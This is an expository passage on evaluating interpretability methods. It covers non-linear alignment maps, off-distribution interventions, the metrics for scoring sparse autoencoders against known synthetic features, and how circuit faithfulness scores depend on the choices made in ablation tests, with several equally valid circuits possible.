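Causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be a rotation. Geiger and colleagues note that their method would be well defined with any invertible, differentiable map, though harder to run. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map is unrestricted, any network can be aligned with any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

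This is because a powerful map can do the computation that the network is supposed to do. If every input produces a different hidden vector, the map can translate each vector into the values of the algorithm's variables plus whatever else is needed to recover the vector. After we swap the carry, the map can translate the result back into a hidden vector that makes the network answer 32, so the swap succeeds even if the network never computed a carry. Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on IOI with randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task.

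The usual response is to restrict the map to rotations, which can compute much less than an unrestricted map. But this assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues also argue that causal abstraction alone gives no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

Even rotations can exploit random structure. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks for the equality task, which has a 16-dimensional input. The IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They take the test as evidence that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure, but the rise also shows that a high IIA in a very wide layer needs to be compared with the IIA from the same search on an untrained copy of the network. Scoring on pairs not used for training guards against a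 memorised alignment.

The issue now matters in practice because non-linear maps can score higher. In the 2025 competition based on MIB, one team extended DAS with non-linear functions. On Llama, its simpler version raised the average IIA for a city's country from 58% to 70% and for its continent from 75% to 84%. For the carry, it scored 53%, against 54% for DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* warns that such a map may have learned the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and calls for more controls. The team's more powerful version did about as well as the simpler one, which is mild evidence against this worry, since a map that learns the variable itself should do better with more power.

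### Activations that no input produces

Swapping only some directions, unlike resampling a component's whole output, can insert an activation the network never produces, because it combines part of one activation with the rest of another. For example, if a layer still holds the ones digits 7 and 5, giving it a carry of 0 creates a combination that no sum produces. Later layers may then behave in ways that reveal little about how they normally work.

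Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that common interventions often push activations away from their natural distribution. They consider this harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if it activates normally dormant pathways, as in Makelov and colleagues' example. They also tested an extra training objective that keeps the swapped activations closer to natural ones.

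Checking whether swapped activations look natural can help to choose between alignments. In the rotated AND network, the failed swap of $h_1$ produced the hidden vector (0.60, 0.94), which none of the four inputs produces. Swaps along the correct directions produce only vectors that also occur naturally. But this check can't be a strict requirement for a variable like the carry, which depends entirely on the ones digits. If the layer still contains those digits, changing the carry alone creates an unnatural combination. To avoid this, the experimenter has to find a later layer where the ones digits are no longer present.

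## Scoring learned features against the true features

Interchange interventions test one hypothesised variable at a time, but a sparse autoencoder returns thousands of directions with no hypothesis about what any of them represents. Researchers use synthetic vectors whose true features they know to find out how many of these directions are correct.

There are three views of what makes a dictionary correct. The first is that its directions should match those of the true features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as finding the true directions from the data alone, without knowing how strongly each feature is present in each example. The main argument for this view is that people label, amplify and remove latents one at a time. If a latent points halfway between two features, amplifying it to strengthen one also strengthens the other.

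On the second view, each latent should be active when its feature is present and inactive otherwise. This matters most to someone who uses a latent as a detector. The third view judges a dictionary by how well it reconstructs the original vectors. Measuring reconstruction doesn't require knowing the true features, so researchers can also do it on real language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind this view, which is that if only a few latents may be active at once, misaligned directions should make the reconstruction much worse.

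### Comparing directions

Let $d_1,\dots,d_N$ be the true directions and $w_1,\dots,w_L$ the directions of the latents, all scaled to length 1. The cosine similarity $s_{ij}=|d_i^{\top}w_j|$ is 1 if the two lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) finds the best match for each direction and averages the results. It has two versions, one per true feature and one per latent:

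$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j s_{ij}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}\max_i s_{ij}.$$

The per-feature version resembles recall because it falls when the dictionary lacks a true feature. The per-latent version resembles precision because it falls when a latent matches no true feature. In both versions, several directions can share the same match.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) does not allow sharing. It gives every direction at most one partner and uses the set of pairs $P$ with the largest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds without trying every combination:

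$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}s_{ij}.$$

The recovery rate is the share of true features whose best cosine is above a chosen threshold. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) defines feature uniqueness as the number of different true features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents.

These statistics give different results in a small example with three true features, all perpendicular to each other, and three latents. The first two latents point along feature 1. The third is an equal mix of features 2 and 3, so its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.707.

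| Statistic | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean maximum cosine per true feature | (1 + 0.707 + 0.707) / 3 | 0.80 |
| Mean maximum cosine per latent | (1 + 1 + 0.707) / 3 | 0.90 |
| One-to-one MCC | (1 + 0.707 + 0) / 3 | 0.57 |
| Recovery rate at a threshold of 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Recovery rate at a threshold of 0.7 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Uniqueness | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |

The score per latent is high because it counts the correct direction twice. The one-to-one score is low because the spare copy has to pair with feature 2 or 3 and is perpendicular to both. At a threshold of 0.7 the dictionary looks perfect, although nobody could use it to amplify feature 2 without also amplifying feature 3.

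The name MCC also covers other calculations. According to *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), Hyvärinen and Morioka proposed MCC in 2016 to measure how well a method recovers source signals. That version correlates the values of variables across examples instead of comparing directions. It needs the best pairing because a method may recover the right variables in a different order, and comparing them in the given order could then produce an average correlation of 0 (*ICE-BeeM*, 2020). *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses the name for a score that matches each concept to its best-correlated latent, so several concepts can share one latent.

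Correlating values makes the score depend on the data as well as on the dictionary. A formula in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) gives the size of the effect. If a latent records one true variable plus $\varepsilon$ times another, and the two have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, then the latent's correlation with the first variable is

$$\frac{1+\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}}.$$

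Suppose a latent equals $z_1+\varepsilon z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are true variables with equal variance. For $\varepsilon=0.5$, the latent's correlation with $z_1$ is 0.89 if the variables are independent and 0.98 if their correlation is 0.8, even though the latent mixes them in the same proportion. Cosines between directions do not depend on the correlation between the variables.

### Comparing when features fire

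A latent's direction comes from the decoder, but the encoder determines when the latent is active, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also treat each latent as a detector for the true feature that its direction matches best. A latent counts as firing whenever its activation is above 0. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences in which the latent fires. They compute F1 from the two, as for circuit edges, and average it over all latents.

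In the example with three latents, suppose features 2 and 3 are equally common and never occur together. The mixed latent fires for both, so as a detector for feature 2 it has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The two copies of feature 1 each have an F1 of 1, so the average over the three latents is 0.89.

Now suppose features 2 and 3 always occur together with equal strength. The mixed latent then fires exactly when feature 2 is present, so its F1 is 1, and the dictionary reconstructs every vector perfectly. Only the direction scores reveal the merge. The merge is arguably not a mistake, since the two features could not be told apart from any amount of such data. The direction scores penalize it because the experimenter built the data from two directions.

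A dictionary can also have the right directions and the right firing pattern but connect them wrongly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) includes a control that shuffles a trained autoencoder's decoder directions among its latents. MCC cannot change, because the set of directions is the same. If latents and features are matched by direction, F1 collapses because most latents are now paired with the wrong feature. If they are matched by how their activity correlates, F1 also stays the same, and only the poor reconstruction reveals the error.

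### Duplicates, splits and merges

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that a sparse autoencoder can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several latents. Scores that use known features differ in how they treat such errors. In the table, a duplicate is a second latent with the same direction and firing pattern. A split feature has two latents with the right direction, each firing on half of the feature's occurrences. A merged latent is an equal mix of two perpendicular features that never occur together.

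| Statistic | Duplicate | Split feature | Merged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean maximum cosine per true feature | no penalty | no penalty | 0.71 for each feature |
| Mean maximum cosine per latent | 1 for each copy | 1 for each latent | 0.71 for the latent |
| One-to-one MCC | spare latent gets a poor match | spare latent gets a poor match | 0.71 for one feature, a poor match for the other |
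| Recovery rate at 0.9 | no penalty | no penalty | misses both features |
| Uniqueness | falls | falls | no penalty |
| F1 of firing | no penalty | 0.67 for each latent | 0.67 for the latent |

One-to-one matching penalizes spare latents only if the dictionary has no more latents than there are true features. In a larger dictionary, the spare latents stay unpaired and do not lower the score.

If the dictionary is too small, the mean maximum cosine per true feature rewards merging. With two true features and only one latent, a latent that matches one feature exactly scores about 0.5, because its cosine with the other feature is near zero. An equal mix of the two scores 0.71. The recovery rate at a threshold of 0.9 ranks the exact match higher, because it recovers one feature and the mix recovers none.

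Some studies count these errors separately. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, calls a feature split if at least two active latents have a cosine of 0.95 or more with it. This definition also includes duplicates, which differ from real splits only in their firing patterns. He calls a latent merged if it is close to a weighted sum of two true features but has a cosine of at most 0.9 with either. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) studies autoencoders trained on both images and text, where a concept can have one direction for images and another for text. Its collapse rate is the share of these pairs of directions that end up in the same latent.

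The same paper measures recovery without matching any latents, by feeding each true direction into the autoencoder and recording the reconstruction error. In the example, the mixed latent can at best reconstruct feature 2 as half of feature 2 plus half of feature 3, which gives a squared error of 0.5. But a small error does not mean that a feature has its own latent, because several latents can together reconstruct a direction that none of them matches.

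### Chance levels and sparse decoders

A random dictionary has a mean maximum cosine well above 0. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is roughly normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. The largest of $m$ such values is about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the best match among $m$ random directions has a cosine of roughly

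$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

| Setting | Directions $m$ | Dimensions $n$ | Approximate chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plascencia's synthetic data | 256 | 64 | 0.42 |
| Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data | 3,200 | 100 | 0.40 |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 0.16 |
| Autoencoder on Gemma-2 2B | 73,728 | 2,304 | 0.10 |

The formula gives somewhat high values in small spaces, where a more exact calculation gives about 0.35 for each of the first two rows. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate 0.15 for their own benchmark. They also print a shorter formula without the factor 2, which would give 0.11.

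An average cosine of 0.4 is therefore close to chance in 100 dimensions, but would be strong evidence of a match in Gemma. The chance level rises slowly with the number of latents $m$ because it depends on $m$ only through its logarithm. Recovery rates at high thresholds need almost no correction for chance, since the probability that a random direction in 100 dimensions has a cosine above 0.8 with a given feature is below $10^{-20}$.

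Cosine similarity can also be too low for a reason that has nothing to do with recovery. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, saves storage by letting each decoder direction use only $d$ of the vector's coordinates. If a true feature is spread evenly over all $n$ coordinates, each coordinate is $\pm1/\sqrt n$, and a direction of length 1 with only $d$ non-zero entries can have a cosine with it of at most

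$$\sqrt{d/n}.$$

In a model with 512 dimensions, the limit is 0.12 for 7 coordinates, 0.31 for 50 and 0.63 for 200. At a threshold of 0.7, none of these dictionaries could recover such a feature, however well their latents fired.

Mendoza-Smith compares his latents with those of ordinary autoencoders by measuring the Jaccard overlap between the sets of inputs that activate them. He calls a latent novel if its best overlap with any reference latent is below 0.1. This measure needs a baseline, because by this rule 68% of the latents in one ordinary autoencoder are novel compared with another that differs only in its random initialization.

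### Good reconstruction without recovery

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance,

$$1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|x-\mathbb E[x]\|^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always returns the average vector. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a high value implies that the dictionary has found the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each example from about 20 of them. They then trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time, so the size and sparsity matched the data.

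The four types of autoencoder compared differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents low. TopK keeps the $k$ most active latents on every input. BatchTopK keeps the most active ones across a batch, so the number kept can vary between inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka also requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the rest.

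When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the true features. Only 3 of the 3,200 had a cosine above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the true features, which shows that they could be found in such a crowded space and that the other three types failed to find them.

In a second version, feature frequencies varied widely, as they seem to in language models. All four types reconstructed the data about equally well, with an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Across both versions, the explained variance of BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka ranged from 0.67 to 0.73.

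The low percentages in the second version somewhat overstate the failure, because they count rare and common features equally and the dictionaries recovered almost only the most common ones. In Korznikov and colleagues' frequency distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. The rarest features occur about once in 300,000 examples. The first version's percentages do not overstate the failure in this way, because every feature was equally common.

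Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether the usual scores can distinguish a trained autoencoder from one that could learn very little. They used real activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, where the true features are unknown. One baseline had random, fixed decoder directions, and another had a random, fixed encoder. In the third, the soft-frozen decoder, each direction started at random and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The table gives the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, and editing measures how well swapping latents changes one fact about an entity without changing others.

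| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The trained and soft-frozen versions also had similar interpretability scores, 0.90 and 0.88. This score measures how accurately a language model predicts whether a latent will fire on a text, given a short description of the latent.

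Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Their abstract compares the trained autoencoders with whichever baseline did best on each score, and no single baseline does well on all of them. With three training runs for each version, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

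The soft-frozen directions are also less random than they sound. The cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37°, which can raise its cosine with a given feature from about 0 to 0.6. However, when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, or 18°, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Those two scores seem to depend little on whether the directions can line up with features. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders rather than a judgment of the autoencoders themselves.

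### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their benchmark to be larger and more realistic than earlier synthetic tests. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with a few common features and many rare ones. Some features can occur only if a more general one is present, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and some tend to occur together. On average, 34 features are present at once. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because autoencoders trained on language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

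One experiment compared five types of autoencoder, each trained with between 15 and 45 active latents and repeated five times per setting. Matryoshka had the best one-to-one MCC and the best F1, although its reconstruction was poor. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but did badly on MCC and F1. It selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before selecting the next.

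A further experiment suggests why. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of features the same, so the features overlapped more. Explained variance fell for every type except Matching Pursuit, for which it rose even though MCC and F1 fell. Matching Pursuit apparently uses the accidental overlap between features to improve its reconstruction. Someone who saw only the explained variance would conclude that Matching Pursuit handles overlapping features best.

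The same type has the best direction and firing scores on the standard benchmark, but the two scores measure different things. Raising the number of active latents increases recall and lowers precision, so F1 is highest where the two balance. MCC uses only the decoder directions, so it need not peak at the same sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not state the sparsity at which either score peaks. For most of their later experiments, they chose 25 active latents as a good setting for most types. This is below the 34 features present on average, but a dictionary with 4,096 latents can represent only some of those features.

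They do report a case in which the two scores move in opposite directions. When they made the strength of each feature vary more from one occurrence to the next, MCC rose and F1 fell for every type of autoencoder. MCC rose because very strong occurrences make a feature's direction easier to learn. F1 fell because very weak occurrences are hard to distinguish from the overlap with other features, so the latent fires at the wrong times. The basic autoencoder with an $L_1$ penalty had the best MCC in this case, although it performed poorly elsewhere.

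The best dictionary detected the true features with an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression classifiers trained on the true labels averaged an F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the vectors contained the information needed to detect these features. The comparison favours the classifiers, because each had a firing threshold tuned to maximise its F1, while a latent counted as firing whenever it was above 0. The classifiers' AUROC was 0.9999, which barely reflects their remaining errors, as with sparse reference circuits.

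Chanin used the same synthetic model to test scores that people rely on when they do not know the true features. He trained 35 autoencoders and checked whether each of these scores rises with the direction and firing scores. One of the tested scores, spurious correlation removal, ablates the latents most associated with an unwanted cue and measures how much less a biased classifier relies on that cue. When the test ablates many latents, this score correlates negatively with the autoencoders' true quality, so it would favour the worse ones.

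### Near misses below the threshold

A recovery rate treats a cosine just below the threshold the same as a cosine of 0. Plascencia's results show how much this matters. He generated data from 256 features in 64 dimensions and trained basic autoencoders with 256 or 512 latents. He was partly studying merging, so in most settings some features could occur only together with another feature. He counted recovery as full only if every true feature had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95.

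None of 200 training runs met this standard, and none produced a merged latent by his definition. Of 51,200 possible matches between features and latents, only 215 reached 0.95. Training for twice as long at the best setting with 256 latents changed almost nothing. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure also produced no full recoveries.

In the best setting with 256 latents, about 23 of the 256 features had a cosine of at least 0.90 with some latent, but only about one reached 0.95. The median best cosine was 0.73, about twice the chance level.

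| Threshold | Largest angle allowed | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18° | about 0.5% |
| 0.90 | 26° | about 9% |
| 0.70 | 46° | more than half |

These figures all describe the same dictionaries. The 0.95 threshold hides that the latents had clearly learned something about the features, while a 0.70 threshold would hide that most were still far from any true direction. Reporting the whole distribution of best cosines, as Plascencia does for one setting, shows both.

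Reconstruction in these runs was nearly perfect, with an error of roughly 0.1% of the vectors' squared length or less. But in the best setting, about 115 latents (45%) were active at a time, although only about six true features were present. Since 64 independent directions are enough to build any vector in a 64-dimensional space, good reconstruction with 115 latents is very weak evidence about which directions are correct. Korznikov and colleagues' result is stronger in this respect because their dictionaries used only about 20 latents at a time.

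### Why published recovery percentages are not comparable

Plascencia uses a threshold of 0.95, and Korznikov and colleagues use 0.8. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which compares training runs with each other instead of with known features, counts two latents as a pair above 0.7. An equal mix of two perpendicular features just passes the 0.7 threshold for both.

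The scores also have different denominators. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for more consistent features across training runs, averages the one-to-one MCC over the smaller of the two sets, as do Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. A dictionary of 4,096 latents that exactly match 4,096 of the 16,384 features in their benchmark would therefore have an MCC of 1, and Chanin includes such a dictionary as a perfect control. Its recovery rate over all true features would be 25%.

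Scores also depend on whether the cosine keeps its sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the absolute value, so a latent that points in exactly the opposite direction to a feature counts as a perfect match. Korznikov and colleagues and Plascencia keep the sign, so they don't count that latent as a match. Keeping the sign makes more sense when feature and latent activations are never negative, because adding the opposite of a feature's direction removes the feature.

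The data may matter more than any of these choices. Features are easier to recover if they are common, rarely occur together and have plenty of dimensions. TopK's recovery rate fell from 99.9% to 43% when Korznikov and colleagues changed only how often each feature occurred. A percentage from one synthetic data set is therefore a poor guide to results on another, and an even poorer guide to results on a language model, where nobody knows how many features there are.

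Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types of autoencoder on SynthSAEBench, but they reported a mean maximum cosine instead of the one-to-one MCC. Their scores therefore can't be compared directly with MCC scores, even on the same data.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance, $k=20$ | Mean maximum cosine, $k=20$ | Explained variance, $k=100$ | Mean maximum cosine, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
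| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka ranks last here but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments. The statistic may partly explain the difference, but the two teams also trained their autoencoders differently, and the benchmark paper reports that Matryoshka is sensitive to such details. When only a few latents could be active at a time, many of Matryoshka's latents almost never fired. A modified training objective reduced this problem and raised Matryoshka's scores.

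It is also unclear what Korznikov and colleagues averaged over. If they again used 3,200 latents, TopK's 0.83 must be an average over latents, because 3,200 latents could not match 16,384 nearly perpendicular features that closely on average. If they averaged over true features, as in their first experiment, the dictionary must have been much larger. An average over latents would not fall just because the dictionary missed most of the features, so 0.83 could mean either that the dictionary recovered many features or that it recovered a few accurately.

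## Whether a network has one correct circuit to score against

Edge overlap, recall and AUROC all need a reference circuit, and they count every departure from it as an error. This makes sense if the network has one correct circuit for the task. If several different circuits are equally correct, a method that finds one other than the reference gets a low score even though its result is correct.

The case for a single correct circuit is that a network performs one definite computation on each input. In a compiled network, researchers also know what that computation is. The case against is that a circuit includes only the parts of the computation that matter for a task, and which parts matter depends on how researchers test them. Several different selections of parts may also pass the same test.

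### The six choices in an ablation test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices that together define an ablation test.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | heads and MLP blocks, separate query, key and value inputs, neurons, or sparse features |
| Type of component | nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
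| Replacement value | an activation from another input, an average, zero, or random noise |
| Token positions | all positions alike, or only the positions that the circuit specifies |
| Direction | corrupt a clean run, or restore clean activations in a corrupted run |
| Set | the circuit itself, or everything outside it |

The last two choices determine what the test measures. Corrupting the circuit in a clean run should destroy the behaviour, and corrupting everything else should preserve it. Restoring the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run should bring the behaviour back, but this is a less strict test of sufficiency than corrupting everything else, because the restored signal can travel along edges outside the circuit.

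Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

### The IOI circuit under other tests

Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% for the IOI circuit by mean-ablating the heads outside the circuit, treating token positions separately. But their circuit also specifies the connections between heads, and ablating heads leaves every connection among the circuit's heads intact, even those outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues therefore ablated edges instead. At the specified token positions, the median faithfulness was well over 100%, so on most prompts the isolated circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. They consider this edge ablation the closest test of the original hypothesis.

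Other changes to the test also moved the score.

| Change | Effect on measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt instead of averages | lower, though the difference was significant only when ablating heads |
| No distinction between token positions | lower |
| More prompts in the average that replaces activations | higher |
| Prompts that name the subject first instead of the indirect object | higher |
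| A percentage for each prompt, then the average of these | much higher |

The last change affects only how the score is averaged over prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's average is 89% of the model's average, but the percentages for the individual prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Prompts on which the model has almost no preference can dominate this second kind of average, and a few prompts in the IOI data had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The average of percentages is therefore not clearly a better summary, but the spread of percentages across prompts is informative. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

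The replacement value can also change the accuracy a failed circuit gets. In one task, Pythia 2.8B names which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Replacing activations throughout the model with their averages leaves accuracy at about 33%, the level of random guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduces accuracy to 0%, because these push the model towards that other sport.

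These results concern the scores of fixed circuits, so they do not by themselves show that a network has several correct circuits. But researchers find a circuit by adding and removing components until the score is satisfactory. Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit, and perhaps a different algorithm, if they had used a different test.

### A compiled network with two references

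The Tracr network for xproportion, which computes the share of "x" tokens so far, gives the clearest example of a reference that depends on the ablation. It has two layers with one head each but uses only the first layer's MLP, which marks the "x" tokens, and the second layer's head, which averages the marks.

The head also has an edge directly from the input. Miller and colleagues inspected the program and found that the network uses only one kind of information from this edge, the position of each token. The head needs it to average over the tokens so far and ignore later ones. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

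- **Zero ablation** removes the position information, and the output becomes wrong. The edge has to be in the circuit.
- **Resample ablation** replaces the edge's activation with its value on another input. The third token is in third position in every input, so the head still gets the right positions and the output does not change. The edge can be left out.

Conmy and colleagues used the edges that zero ablation requires as the reference, but their main comparison ran the discovery methods with resample ablation. This mismatch could explain ACDC's low scores in that comparison. For example, its AUROC on list reversal was 0.200, which is the score a method gets under pessimistic segments if it finds 3 of the 15 reference edges and no false ones. ACDC may have returned a correct circuit for resample ablation and lost points for omitting edges that carry only positions.

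Miller and colleagues kept resample ablation and changed the reference to match. ACDC, SP and HISP then all recovered both circuits perfectly. Miller and colleagues had also changed SP and HISP to work on edges instead of nodes, which may account for part of their improvement. ACDC already worked on edges, so the mismatch between reference and ablation is enough to explain its earlier failure.

Conmy and colleagues knew of the problem and describe randomising the position information in the corrupted inputs, because ACDC otherwise misses components that depend only on position. The low scores suggest that this change was not in effect for the ROC comparison. With randomised positions, a reference circuit would need the edge from the input to the head even under resample ablation, so the reference depends on the corrupted inputs as well as on the type of ablation.

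Both references are valid. The larger one describes everything the network needs to produce the output, and the smaller one describes how the output depends on the tokens. Miller and colleagues draw the same distinction for IOI. A researcher can use zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, or mean ablation to take that mechanism for granted and study what determines which name the model outputs.

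Trained language models also contain nearly constant signals. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B for their effect under zero ablation on questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Resampling their activations from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations barely differed between questions. These neurons would therefore appear in a reference circuit based on zero ablation but not in one based on resampling.

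### Errors in references found by hand

Reference circuits for language models may also be wrong. Conmy and colleagues warn that the manual circuits probably include unnecessary edges and lack some important ones, which limits what anyone can conclude from their ROC curves. Their measurements on the Docstring task support this warning.

| Docstring circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the full model | Mean logit difference |
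|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Reference circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, small circuit | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, optimising the logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, large circuit | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

On average, the reference circuit ranks a wrong answer above the correct one, while the 98-edge ACDC circuit behaves much more like the full model. Yet even if the ACDC circuit contained all 37 reference edges, its other 61 edges would count as false positives, giving it a precision of 38%. The researchers who found the reference circuit had suggested these 37 edges but lacked the software to test them.

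The other two manual references do better. The IOI reference has a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts, and the Greater-Than reference has a probability difference of 72%, compared with 84%. But they are not complete either. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with a low threshold, it found several heads that the original study had not reported. We can't determine from the reference whether ACDC was wrong to include these heads or the original study missed them.

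Errors in a reference are especially harmful if they favour some methods over others. Random errors would mostly lower every method's score, but a reference reflects the experiments that produced it, and different methods can select very different parts of a network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared EAP-IG with another attribution method, RelP. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a component-level Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If EAP-IG's circuit for one task were the reference, RelP's circuit for the same task would probably score lower than EAP-IG's circuit for the other task.

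### Many circuits that pass the same test

More than one circuit may pass a fixed test, even when the network is perfectly known. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They ran each possible circuit with all other nodes and edges removed, and called it perfect if it gave the right answer on all the validation data.

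They found 85 perfect circuits. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, whose values were consistent with the neurons' activations. On average, each circuit had 536 valid interpretations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for groups of neurons that matched its variables. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. A perfect score therefore did not establish which algorithm the network followed or where it stored the variables.

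The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity for each task, but this effect levelled off after four gates.

The counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. If a circuit works and ten other edges have no effect on its answers, the 1,024 possible combinations of those edges each give a perfect circuit with the same core. The criterion is also fairly loose, since a circuit only has to give the right answers, not match the network's exact output. However, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest candidate still left more than one explanation.

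Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They used gradient descent to search for an indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. With the rest of the network set to zero, each circuit chose the right name on every prompt.

| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
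| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits shared 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46, though Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance. The shared edges may also be unusually important. Removing the first circuit leaves all but those 96 of the second circuit's edges in place, yet the network fails. Either some of the shared edges are necessary, or the many remaining edges outside the second circuit interfere.

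Twenty such searches gave circuits averaging about 930 edges, and only 11 edges appeared in all twenty circuits. Those 11 edges alone were over 90% accurate, but Chen and colleagues argue that even this apparent core is not essential. They reduced it to three edges, which were 86.7% accurate, and repeated the search with those three forbidden. The search no longer found a single good circuit for all IOI prompts, but it found one for each of the two orders in which the names can appear.

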